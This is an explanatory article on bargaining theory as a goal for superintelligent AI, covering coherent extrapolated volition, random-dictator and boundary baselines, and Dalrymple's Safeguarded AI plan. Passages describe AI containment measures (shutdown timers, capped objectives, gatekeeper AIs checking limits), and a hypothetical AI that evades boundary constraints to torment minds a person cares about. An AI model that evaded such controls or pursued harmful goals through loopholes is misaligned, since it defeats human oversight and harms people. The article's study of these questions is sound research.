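# Cooperative bargaining baselines for aligning advanced AI systems

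## What a fair Pareto improvement is and how it was proposed for AI

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A fair Pareto improvement also divides the gains according to a defensible rule. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have debated whether fair Pareto improvements would be a suitable goal for a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A superintelligence with this goal would try to make everyone better off than they would be if nobody built one. It would divide the gains using a rule from bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms.

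### Goals for an AI that serves many people

An alignment target is the goal that designers try to give an AI, as distinct from the method of giving it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) distinguished the technical problem of keeping a goal stable in a system that rewrites itself from the problem of "choosing something nice to do with the AI". He did not think choosing the goal was the hardest part, but he argued that a project could solve every technical problem and still fail by giving the AI a bad goal.

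An AI that serves one person can aim for some version of what that person wants, but an AI that serves many people needs a way to settle their conflicts. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, gives the example of two people who ask for juice when the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind that both like or, failing that, one that one person likes and the other does not mind, perhaps flipping a coin over who gets their way. A coin flip is tolerable for juice, but much less so when the loser has to live under whatever the winner wanted a superintelligence to do with the world.

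Yudkowsky's own answer was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the oldest detailed proposal for such a target. Under CEV, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people into a particular future. CEV does not compare each person's outcome with what that person would otherwise have had, so it does not guarantee that every individual ends up at least as well off. One variant, parliamentary CEV (PCEV), does have delegates for each person negotiate from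 a fallback, but Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note on Arbital's page that this particular fallback gives dangerous power to people who want others to suffer.

### The bargaining problem

Bargaining theory starts from that comparison with a fallback. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* informally defines a bargaining problem as one in which several agents have to decide how to divide value among themselves. The formal definition has four parts.

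- The parties are the people or groups whose interests the bargain has to respect.
- Each party has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number. A higher number means that the party prefers the outcome.
- The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that some available course of action would produce.
- The baseline, or disagreement point, is the combination of utilities that the parties get if they reach no agreement.

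For n parties, the baseline is d = (d₁, …, dₙ) and an outcome is u = (u₁, …, uₙ). The outcome is a Pareto improvement on the baseline if uᵢ ≥ dᵢ for every party i and uⱼ > dⱼ for at least one party j.

In an invented example, Ann has a utility of 30 and Ben has 10 without a superintelligence, so the baseline is (30, 10). An AI could bring about (75, 55), which is a Pareto improvement because Ann and Ben each gain 45. It could also bring about (150, 9), which is not a Pareto improvement because Ben loses 1, even though Ann gains 120 and the total is higher (159 rather than 130).

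If we compare outcomes by total utility, whether Ann's large gain outweighs Ben's small loss depends on the units. A utility function records one person's preferences and has no natural scale, so Ben's numbers could all be a hundred times larger without any change in what he prefers. His baseline would then be 1,000, and the two outcomes would be (75, 5,500) and (150, 900). The first outcome would now have the higher total, 5,575 against 1,050, whereas the second had the higher total on the original scale. The Pareto test gives the same result on both scales because it compares each person's numbers only with that person's own. A designer who wants to maximise the total must first find a way to measure Ann's satisfaction against Ben's, and people who disagree about values are likely to disagree about that too.

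A matching weakness of the test is that it accepts very unequal gains, such as (100, 12), where Ann gains 70 and Ben gains 2. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay on coalitions of humans and AIs, notes a similar limit of Coase's theorem, the result in economics that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient agreement. The theorem alone does not determine whether the distribution is fair. The proposal includes the word "fair" for this reason. Dalrymple chose the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains over the baseline and so strongly disfavors outcomes where anyone gains almost nothing.

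The Center on Long-Term Risk works on a different concept with a similar name, "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to agents' bargaining strategies that make all parties better off whatever the original strategies were. The parties need not agree on what counts as fair.

### Item 13 of Dalrymple's list

David Dalrymple, a mathematician and software engineer who writes online as davidad, brought these ideas together for AI in August 2023. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (Dalrymple, 2023) sets out thirteen problems with a short solution for each. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) took its catalogue of "orthodox" alignment problems from this list.

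Item 13 is the only one that Dalrymple framed as an ethical duty. He wrote that people who propose a pivotal process, a course of action large enough to end the period of acute danger from AI, must make it come "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". Dalrymple did not claim that a perfect improvement for billions of people exists, and because the duty is only to come as close as possible, a process that narrowly misses could still satisfy it.

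He asked for the improvement to hold when each citizen judges the outcome by his or her own values. He also asked for it to hold from a "depersonalized well-being perspective", which most naturally means an assessment of how well people's lives go, regardless of whose lives they are or what they believe. The two judgements can differ. A drug that made everyone placid might raise measured well-being even though many of those who took it would have hated the prospect. A man devoted to a cause might welcome an outcome that left him ill and poor. Requiring both tests protects people from a planner who would impose a theory of happiness on them, and gives some protection to people whose own values would lead them to accept a miserable life, but it also means that fewer outcomes pass.

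Dalrymple proposed accepting differing models of the world and differing specifications from all stakeholders, then searching for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy". A random dictator policy draws one person by lot and lets that person decide. It is attractive as a baseline because each of n people has the same 1/n chance of deciding, and neither wealth nor military power improves anyone's starting position. Dalrymple justified the combination as balancing fairness and Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no party can be made better off without making another worse off.

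His moral argument is very short. Other items on the list refer to technical papers, but item 13 refers to "moral philosophy?". He put more weight on a practical reason: engineers, governments and other stakeholders need to feel good about what they are working on and be able to work together without hiding their goals. A government that expects a project to leave it worse off than no project at all has a strong reason to obstruct it, or to join and conceal its own goals. If every participant can expect to gain under the project's rule, that reason largely disappears. Advocates of CEV make a related argument. According to Arbital, people who disagree about particular outcomes can still commit in advance to a fair procedure, and they find this easier before anyone knows what it will recommend.

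### What the dictator may choose

Thomas Cederborg, a critic of PCEV, objected under the list that a random-dictator baseline would let a few fanatics extract terrible concessions from everyone else because of what they would do if chosen as dictator. Dalrymple, commenting as davidad, replied that he meant the dictator would only choose which Pareto improvement to carry out, with "no superintelligence" as the baseline. The dictator could not hurt people he or she considers heretics, because that would make them worse off than if nobody had built a superintelligence.

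The proposal thus has two baselines, one inside the other. More invented outcomes for Ann and Ben show how they work together.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Improvement on no superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 30 | 10 | (baseline) |
| Ann's favourite of all | 150 | 9 | No |
| Ben's favourite of all | 5 | 90 | No |
| Ann's favourite improvement | 100 | 12 | Yes |
| Ben's favourite improvement | 32 | 80 | Yes |
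| Shared outcome | 75 | 55 | Yes |

If a fair coin decides who becomes an unrestricted dictator, the outcome is (150, 9) if Ann wins and (5, 90) if Ben wins. The expected utilities are 77.5 for Ann and 49.5 for Ben. The shared outcome is not an improvement on this baseline, because Ann prefers the coin toss. However, if Ben wins the toss, her utility falls from 30 to 5.

Under the clarified rule, the coin leads to (100, 12) or (32, 80), with expected utilities of 66 and 46. Neither person drops below the baseline, whoever wins. The shared outcome now gives each person 9 points more than the coin does in expectation, and no other outcome in the table beats the coin for both. On the natural reading of the list and the comment together, the AI would select this bargain. The no-superintelligence baseline sets the minimum each party receives, and the lottery among improvements affects how they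 divide the rest.

### The plan around the proposal

Item 13 belongs to a larger plan, which Dalrymple first called an Open Agency Architecture and later Safeguarded AI. In Dalrymple's list, designers would keep a very capable system contained and extract from it only plans for limited tasks, rather than giving a superintelligence control of the future with a bargain as its permanent goal. They would specify only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few constructive jobs, such as supplying clean water, not everything that people value. This would give people more time to solve what he called the CEV-style alignment problem, which he considered harder than reducing the risk of extinction.

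Several safeguards limit what the system does with a task. A shutdown timer replaces the shutdown button, so the human stakeholders can change course at regular intervals. The system's target score has an upper limit, for example a 98% probability of success, because a system that seeks ever greater certainty always has a use for more power. The score also falls as the world departs from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. In the comments, Dalrymple added time-bounded utility functions as a fail-safe against locking the world into one path.

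Under these limits, the parties divide only the gains from a bounded plan over a limited period. They can negotiate again when the period ends, so a poor bargain does less harm than it would if it settled the whole future. There is also less to divide, because the penalty for departing from the undisturbed course of events holds back large benefits along with large harms. The parties are human beings. Some theorists expect superintelligent systems to make a "values handshake", a deal to pursue a blend of their goals. Dalrymple argued in item 9 that humans could not be full parties to such a deal, and that people should therefore keep superintelligent capabilities in a box rather than negotiate with them.

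The whole scheme depends on international agreement. Under item 3 of the list, states should negotiate the objectives of any pivotal process without creating a world government.

### Bargaining in the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple took the plan to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, which backed it with £59 million. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed "gatekeepers", AI systems that check against a mathematical model of the world whether another AI stays within agreed limits. Dalrymple warned that a recipe for AI that provably obeys any specification would also work for a specification that ignores some of the people it affects. One strand of the programme, TA1.4, was therefore to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, and to suggest "quantitative bargaining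 solutions".

The document also contains a rough model of why rival states and companies might cooperate. Dalrymple argued that if the safe route took less than fifteen years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime, the players could agree to follow it, and none would gain by defecting alone. This restates the practical reason in item 13 in strategic terms, since each player has to expect more from the joint plan than from going ahead without it.

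The call for proposals that followed in October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for work on these social questions. ARIA wanted to know which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. It also suggested developing a way to explore the Pareto frontier (the set of outcomes on which no further Pareto improvement is possible) by machine learning, and to find a policy that carries out the chosen bargain in a reasonable number of steps. The Nash solution and the random dictator are not on the call's list of open problems, so researchers were free to propose other rules. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of grant holders lists six teams. One of them, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, studies how to aggregate people's safety preferences using social choice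 theory, which deals with turning many individual preferences into one decision.

In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and expand its mathematical tools. He discussed verified software and cyber defence but not bargaining. He has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, and Nora Ammann has succeeded him as director.

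Bargaining has a smaller role in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026 (Ammann, 2026). Ammann still seeks quantitative bargaining solutions for combining preferences about risk, and adds the case in which information about those preferences is partial or uncertain. She has in mind applications such as secure software and energy grids, where the affected parties are easier to identify than "all citizens". She also judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. That affects item 13, because the practical argument for a fair Pareto improvement assumes stakeholders who are prepared to negotiate. Her judgement does not affect the moral argument, and if anything it makes the mathematics more useful, since bargains among a few parties over a power grid can test methods that nobody could try first on the whole of humanity.

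### The choices a specifier faces

Turning Dalrymple's sentence into a specification requires answering a series of questions, and their order matters because earlier answers limit later ones.

1. From which baseline does the AI measure gains? Measured from (30, 10), the outcome (75, 55) gives Ann and Ben equal gains. If the baseline were (70, 10), the same outcome would give Ann 5 and Ben 45.
2. What would happen in the baseline world? "No superintelligence" does not mean no AI, and Ann's 30 is a forecast of her life in a world that still has ordinary AI, medical progress and wars.
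3. Who are the parties, and does any outcome pass the test for all of them? Each new party adds a condition, so the set of improvements can shrink but never grow. A wish that someone else be worse off, held for its own sake, can empty it.
4. Which preferences count? The AI might go by what people want today or by what they would want after learning and reflecting more. It might include their wishes about other people's lives or leave them out.
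5. Which rule selects one outcome from the many that pass?
6. By what standard can people judge whether that division is fair? Equal gains from an unequal baseline leave Ann with more than Ben, and some will object to that.
7. How does the AI treat threats? A party that expects a bargain may commit itself to doing harm if the others do not concede, in the hope of a better deal.
8. Whose probabilities does the AI use when the parties disagree about the risks? Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two players with different beliefs who build one machine to act for both, and found that existing methods for balancing several objectives did not cover their case.

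## Choosing a baseline: random dictator, protected boundaries or no superintelligence

The baseline in a bargain rules out any outcome that leaves some party below it. It also influences how the parties divide the gains above it, because a party that would lose little if they failed to agree can hold out for more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call the baseline crucial to the outcome for both reasons.

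When a company and a union negotiate, the baseline is what will happen if the talks fail, perhaps a strike. An AI that calculates a bargain on behalf of billions of people doesn't hold talks that could fail, so its designers have to choose a baseline. The main candidates are a lottery over who decides, a world in which people respect one another's boundaries, and a world without superintelligence.

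### A lottery instead of majority rule

The random-dictator baseline comes from a method for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that such a person could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence (degree of belief) in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the idea its first full treatment.

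Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most. Her credence is 40% in a view that only human welfare matters, 30% in one that also counts pigs, 10% in one that counts clams as well, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. They expect her parliament to settle on the curry, although only the 10% view requires it, because the other delegates have no strong objection to curry and most of them object strongly to pork.

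Under simple majority voting, delegates with 51% of the votes would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the parliament actually carries out whichever option gets the most votes. Because the delegates are imaginary, the theory can assume they don't know this. The lottery serves as a baseline because it determines what each delegate expects if no deal is reached. Without a deal, every delegate votes for a personal favourite, and the expected result is the same as drawing a dictator at random.

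In Parliamentary CEV (PCEV), the delegates represent people instead of moral theories. Arbital uses the parliament to reassure animal-rights activists that they do not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it.

Cederborg's later essay, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, explains what happens without the lottery. Many voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, meaning that an option wins if it beats every other option in a one-to-one vote. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that follows any of these rules would act on that preference, however weak. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a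 majority that cares so little, but a majority with a superintelligence on its side would not face that risk.

In an invented example, a 51% majority's favourite outcome is worth 1 to its members and −100 to the minority. The minority's favourite is worth 1 to its own members and 0.5 to the majority. A shared future is worth 0.9 to everyone. Under majority rule, the majority chooses its favourite and gets 1. Under the lottery, it expects only 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.755, so it prefers the shared future.

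The minority's expected utility is 0.51 × (−100) + 0.49 × 1 = −50.51. It escapes persecution by making a deal, but it would accept a deal far worse than the shared future.

### Why worse harm buys more

That weakness is the basis of Cederborg's objection to PCEV, which Yudkowsky restated with figures in his 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone but themselves. They want this for its own sake and are not bluffing. Hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing, so for an ordinary person heaven scores 1, nothing scores 0 and hell scores −100. If everyone else would choose heaven, an ordinary person's expected value from the lottery is:

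0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

An ordinary person would therefore accept a deal that gives the hostile 1% the entire future and everyone else nothing, because 0 is better than −0.01.

More generally, if a share p of the population would create a hell h times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − p) − ph to everyone else. With p fixed at 1%, h determines the worst deal an ordinary person would accept.

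| How bad hell is, compared with how good heaven is | Worst deal an ordinary person would accept |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.98 |
| 10 times | 0.89 |
| 50 times | 0.49 |
| 100 times | −0.01 |
| 1,000 times | −9.01 |

The number of hostile people is the same in every row, so they gain bargaining power only by wanting something worse. In the last row, ordinary people would agree to a future much worse than nothing to avoid a 1% chance of an even worse one.

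Cederborg's original thought experiment is an extreme example of this. A few fanatics believe that heretics deserve the greatest punishment an AI can devise. They would give up their small chance of imposing it in return for the near certainty of a lesser punishment, and the heretics' delegates agree. In the lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that this heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The deal holds as long as a superintelligence could think of something far worse.

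Potential victims can also end up on opposite sides. Cederborg describes a case in which half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics offer to spare them if they vote to punish the rest. They accept because it is the only way they can be sure of escaping punishment.

The problem extends to the activists the parliament was supposed to reassure. Cederborg compares Todd, who opposes all suffering, with Jeff, who mainly wants other people to have the right moral views. When Jeff learns that well-informed people would still choose to eat meat, he wants them punished. Nobody could tell the two men apart in a political debate, but in PCEV, Jeff's wish to punish people would give him more influence than a large number of people like Todd.

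### Yudkowsky's concession and other replies

Yudkowsky accepted the objection, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added that anyone who cannot reliably see the point, potentially including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV. The parliamentary version had by then been public for about seven years. Cederborg takes the delay as evidence that serious flaws in an alignment target can be hard to see, even when the argument that reveals them is short.

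Others were less worried, and one reply is that true fanatics are too rare to matter. Rarity does help, but only in proportion. The lottery becomes worthless to ordinary people once h exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 99 for a group of 1%, 999 for one person in a thousand and 999,999 for one in a million. Whether rarity is enough depends on how bad an outcome can be compared with how good heaven is.

Some critics answer that there should be a limit on how bad any outcome can count in a person's utility function. If hell can never be more than 100 times as bad as heaven is good, a hostile group of one in a thousand lowers the value of the lottery only to 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899. Such a limit protects against tiny groups, but not against the 1% in Yudkowsky's example. Cederborg doubts that the limit would be low, since a superintelligence could tailor the worst outcome to each victim. A related suggestion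 is that future minds might be designed with equal capacities for happiness and suffering (h = 1), in which case the hostile 1% could extract very little. But the people whose delegates would negotiate have evolved minds, which may be capable of much more suffering than happiness.

The most hopeful reply is that nobody would still want eternal torture after enough learning and reflection. PCEV uses extrapolated preferences, so hatred based on a mistake should disappear before the negotiations begin. Cederborg responds that the rule is flawed even without religious fanatics. Sadists or people with a stable compulsion to hurt others would also have the advantage, and whoever still had the most severe wish after reflection would have the largest one. Reflection might well reduce the problem, but it would have to work on almost everyone to make the random-dictator baseline safe, and a designer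 can't check that in advance.

Removing the lottery would stop the fanatics but would again let a 51% majority impose its will on everyone else. An alternative is to keep the lottery but restrict the dictator's options, as Dalrymple did by allowing only improvements on a world without superintelligence.

### Baselines that move with the options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered the same choice for moral theories, in more general terms. They use a version of the Nash bargaining solution in which each theory's influence depends on the credence pᵢ that a person has in it. The chosen outcome maximises

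(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

where uᵢ is the outcome's value according to theory i and dᵢ is the baseline. They discuss three types of baseline:

- The anti-utopia point combines the worst available result for each theory. No single option need be that bad for all of them at once.
- The random-dictator point is what the lottery in Bostrom's parliament would be expected to yield without a deal.
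- An exogenous point comes from outside the list of options. It might represent doing nothing, or doing whatever is best for non-moral reasons.

The anti-utopia point has an obvious drawback, which appears in the example of a grant-maker called Abdullah. He must judge four applications by two theories, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
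|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiment, but counting it towards the anti-utopia point changes the Nash solution when we have equal credence in the two theories. With the experiment included, the baseline is (−50, 0) and the Nash solution is the cash transfers (60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease). Without it, the baseline is (10, 0) and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease (5 × 9 = 45, against 0 × 10 = 0 for the cash transfers). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to calculate the anti-utopia point only from options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat experiment.

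The repair would not help with hostile people. Hell is on the Pareto frontier if someone likes it best, because any change would make that person worse off.

To illustrate this rule with Yudkowsky's figures, suppose that ordinary people and the hostile 1% are dividing all future resources, and that each side's score is the share it receives, from 0 to 1. The hostile group likes hell only slightly more than owning everything, so it scores both at about 1. The fixed baseline gives everyone a score of 0. Each person has equal weight, so the exponents are 0.99 and 0.01. The table shows the share that ordinary people would receive under each type of baseline.

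| Baseline | Hell 100 times as bad | Hell 1,000 times as bad | Hell 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictator | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0 for everyone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The middle row is less alarming than Yudkowsky's conclusion that 1% of people could take everything when hell is 100 times as bad. He calculates the worst deal that ordinary people would accept, which a hostile group would get if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The Nash rule divides the gains from agreeing, so the same group gets only 2%, and in this illustration it takes everything once hell is about 9,900 times as bad. Greater harm still brings more power under the Nash rule, and a superintelligence that could invent new torments might well exceed the higher threshold.

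Unlike an exogenous baseline, the anti-utopia and random-dictator baselines both depend on which options are available. When a new technology makes a terrible new outcome possible, these baselines get worse for the people who would suffer it.

A fixed baseline can still be a bad one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with 1% credence can determine the outcome if the baseline is terrible according to the 99% theory but involves almost no loss according to the 1% theory. An exogenous baseline would give a small minority of people the same power if it were terrible for most of the others.

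### Why moral theories are safer parties than people

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that Bostrom's lottery was reasonable where he first used it, with moral theories, because it would be very surprising if someone put credence in a theory that demanded the greatest possible harm to another. But among billions of people, some are certain to want others hurt. Because the procedure is the same in both cases, people applied their intuitions about the lottery among moral theories to the lottery among people, where those intuitions fail.

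This is partly true, but theories can also be directly opposed without malice. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the case of Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Under total utilitarianism, she should fund a fertility programme that leads to two more births. Under anti-natalism, she should fund a contraception programme that leads to two fewer. If she splits her money, the two gifts cancel out. Paying for bed nets against malaria has some value under both theories, so representatives who could bargain would agree on that, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think Jane should choose it too. The lottery arithmetic only requires that each theory's favourite option be among the worst for the other, as it is here. Yudkowsky's note also covers such preferences, since it includes people whose wishes merely happen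 to produce what others most want to avoid.

The smaller stakes do more to make Jane's case safe. She can give away her savings, but she cannot fill the universe with whatever anti-natalists or utilitarians would most regret. In PCEV, the options include anything a superintelligence could do. Jane can also ignore the parliament's decision if it seems monstrous, while there may be nobody who can overrule the result of PCEV. The losers in PCEV are also people, who can suffer, unlike an outvoted theory.

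Designers might hope to avoid choosing a baseline by adding up everyone's preferences instead. For moral uncertainty, the main alternative to bargaining is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which weights each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory. One version first rescales the scores so that they have the same spread under every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of this approach in 2019, but in the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they treat the comparison as an open question.

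Among people, rescaling creates a new way for someone with extremely narrow preferences to control the outcome, even if they aren't hostile. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes Bob, who gives the highest possible score to one future and the lowest to all the others. If there are N possible futures and everyone's scores must have the same variance, Bob's preferred future ends up worth roughly √N points more to him than any other. With 10²⁴ futures, that gap is a trillion points. An ordinary person who finds half of the futures good and half bad has a gap of only 2 points between them, which adds up to 16 billion points for a population of 8 billion. Bob would therefore win even if everyone else thought his future was the worst possible.

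### Respect for boundaries

Andrew Critch has proposed a fixed baseline that does not require a forecast. Standard bargaining solutions assume that each party has a constant level of utility to fall back on, but Critch observes that real fallbacks are seldom constant. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business meeting, for example, the other side may call the police instead of going home. Nash discussed this limitation in 1953, three years after publishing his solution. A fallback can serve as a baseline only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation.

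For many people the protection is a home. Norms against attacking others, and in favour of letting people do as they like in private, give everyone a place to return to if a deal falls through. Critch suggests, as a direction for research, that boundaries could supply the missing baseline in general. By a boundary he means a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as those around bodies, minds, territories and parts of cyberspace. The division must really exist in the world, so an arbitrary rule or social norm does not count as a boundary, although norms often protect boundaries. He also regards human extinction from AI as a question about boundaries, since it would breach the boundary of every human body.

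A boundary baseline assumes that, without a deal, everyone stays within their own boundaries. This differs sharply from a realistic prediction of what would happen. A powerful state might do very well by destroying a weak minority and negotiating with whoever is left, so a baseline based on prediction would give that state a strong fallback and the minority almost none. Under a boundary baseline, the state's power to invade does not improve its position. Yudkowsky's hostile 1% would also gain nothing from wanting to create hell, because they could not create it without crossing other people's boundaries.

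It is hard to say where the boundaries are. Living things have to exchange food, waste and information with their surroundings, so every useful boundary has openings, and someone must decide which exchanges are allowed. A factory's smoke enters its neighbours' lungs, and states go to war over their borders. Much of what a superintelligence could make available, such as the resources of other star systems, is outside anyone's boundary today. The baseline can protect what people already have, but it gives little guidance about who may use the rest if they fail to agree.

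Cederborg objects to relying on boundaries, or "membranes", for protection from an AI that has adopted a goal of hurting someone. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* connects his work on membranes to a broader claim about any AI that takes its goals from a group. Such an AI could be very good at getting around constraints. If its goals include hurting a man called Steve, it can attack whatever Steve cares about. For example, it could create tormented minds, like those in Cederborg's earlier thought experiment, whose suffering Steve would find unbearable, without touching his body, home or property. Cederborg concludes that Steve should care most about whether he has any real influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts.

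This is a strong argument against using boundaries as the only safeguard, but a weaker one against using them as a baseline, where they only set the minimum for how well off the AI must leave each person. If the AI must leave Steve at least as well off, by his own values, as he would be if everyone respected boundaries, then tormenting minds he cares about violates that requirement even though it doesn't cross his boundary.

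### What "no superintelligence" fixes

The no-superintelligence baseline is also exogenous, but it describes a world that could exist. Designers using it don't have to decide which boundaries are legitimate.

This baseline removes the power that PCEV gives to hostile preferences. If a world without superintelligence scores 0 for everyone in Yudkowsky's example, a hostile dictator who may choose only improvements cannot push ordinary people below 0. The lottery is then worth at least 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 to them. This figure would stay the same even if the dictator wanted a hell 10,000 times as bad, because the AI could never create it under this rule and nobody has to make concessions to prevent it. The baseline also stops the 51% majority from persecuting the other 49%, since persecution would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

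The no-superintelligence baseline still includes harm that people could do without a superintelligence. The effects of armies, secret police and ordinary AI therefore count towards each person's minimum. Suppose that two states can share a benefit worth 1, and that without a deal there is a 50% chance that the stronger state will attack. The weaker state would lose 1 in an attack, and the stronger would gain nothing on net. The baseline is then 0 for the stronger state and −0.5 for the weaker. The Nash solution divides the total gain of 1.5 equally, so the stronger state ends up with 0.75 and the weaker with 0.25. If the baseline assumed respect for borders, each would get 0.5. A state might also plan an attack purely to improve its share, which raises the separate problem of strategic threats.

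The two fixed baselines therefore suit different purposes. The protected-boundaries baseline better avoids rewarding people for violence they could already commit. The no-superintelligence baseline is closer to what governments would compare a project with when deciding whether to support it, and Dalrymple's practical argument depends on that comparison. A strong state that expects to gain from an attack would see a boundary baseline as a loss and might prefer to stay out.

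Limiting the AI to Pareto improvements also has critics. Cederborg, for example, argues that no action would be a Pareto improvement for a large population. Even if some actions are, the limit only guarantees that each person will be at least as well off as they would have been without a superintelligence. The AI has to estimate how well off each person would have been in that world, which nobody will observe.

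## Describing the world without superintelligence

Designers who define a baseline as "no superintelligence" exclude one technology but leave the rest of the world unspecified. They could mean at least four different worlds.

### Four versions of the baseline

- **The present, frozen.** Technology, institutions and death rates stay as they are today.
- **A forecast with ordinary AI.** AI stays at or somewhat above its current level, while medicine, employment and international conflict develop as they otherwise would.
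- **An enforced ban.** States stop everyone from building a superintelligence, and people bear the costs of enforcement.
- **A forecast that includes rivals.** The project in question builds nothing, but someone else might.

The frozen present is the easiest baseline to measure because it requires no forecast, but it could never happen. It leaves out the medical progress and wars that would have happened. The forecast with ordinary AI is the most natural reading of Dalrymple's phrase, but it doesn't explain what stops people from building a superintelligence.

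A ban would explain why a world has no superintelligence, but it would be hard to arrange and could do harm. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways even a pause could backfire. Research might move underground or into military programmes. Enforcement might require a powerful system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A temporary measure might also become permanent.

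Some developers use the version with rivals as their comparison, although it is not strictly a world without superintelligence. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

The earlier invented example of Ann and Ben shows how much the choice matters. The forecast with ordinary AI gives them (30, 10). In the frozen present, Ann misses some medical advances but Ben keeps a job that ordinary AI would have taken, which gives them (24, 16). A ban slows medicine and brings surveillance, which gives them (26, 8). If there is a 30% chance that a rival builds a superintelligence that leaves both with 0, the baseline is 70% of the forecast, or (21, 7). The last column assumes that the AI can divide 130 points between them in any way.

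| Baseline | Ann | Ben | Is (27, 13) an improvement? | Is (22, 8) an improvement? | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen present | 24 | 16 | No | No | (69, 61) |
| Ordinary AI | 30 | 10 | No | No | (75, 55) |
| Enforced ban | 26 | 8 | Yes | No | (74, 56) |
| Rivals included | 21 | 7 | Yes | Yes | (72, 58) |

Ben would argue for the frozen present and Ann for the forecast with ordinary AI. Both could do so honestly, because both baselines fit the description "no superintelligence".

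Including rivals in the baseline also lets two reckless projects justify each other. Suppose two companies each believe their own AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone, that the rival's has a 50% chance, and that the rival will go ahead if they don't. Each can claim to improve on its baseline by reducing the risk from 50% to 40%, even though there would be no risk from either if both stopped. A baseline that includes rivals may help a company decide what to do in a race, but it is a poor standard for an agreement that could end the race. It also gives parties a reason to make the baseline worse on purpose, which is a form of threat.

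### Where ordinary AI ends

By October 2026, the best AI systems could solve some mathematical problems that had defeated specialists, find and exploit flaws in software, and write much of the code used to develop their successors. People still set the direction of this research and often had to step in. Such systems are far better than most people at some tasks and unreliable at others, so it is unclear how much further they could improve and still count as ordinary AI.

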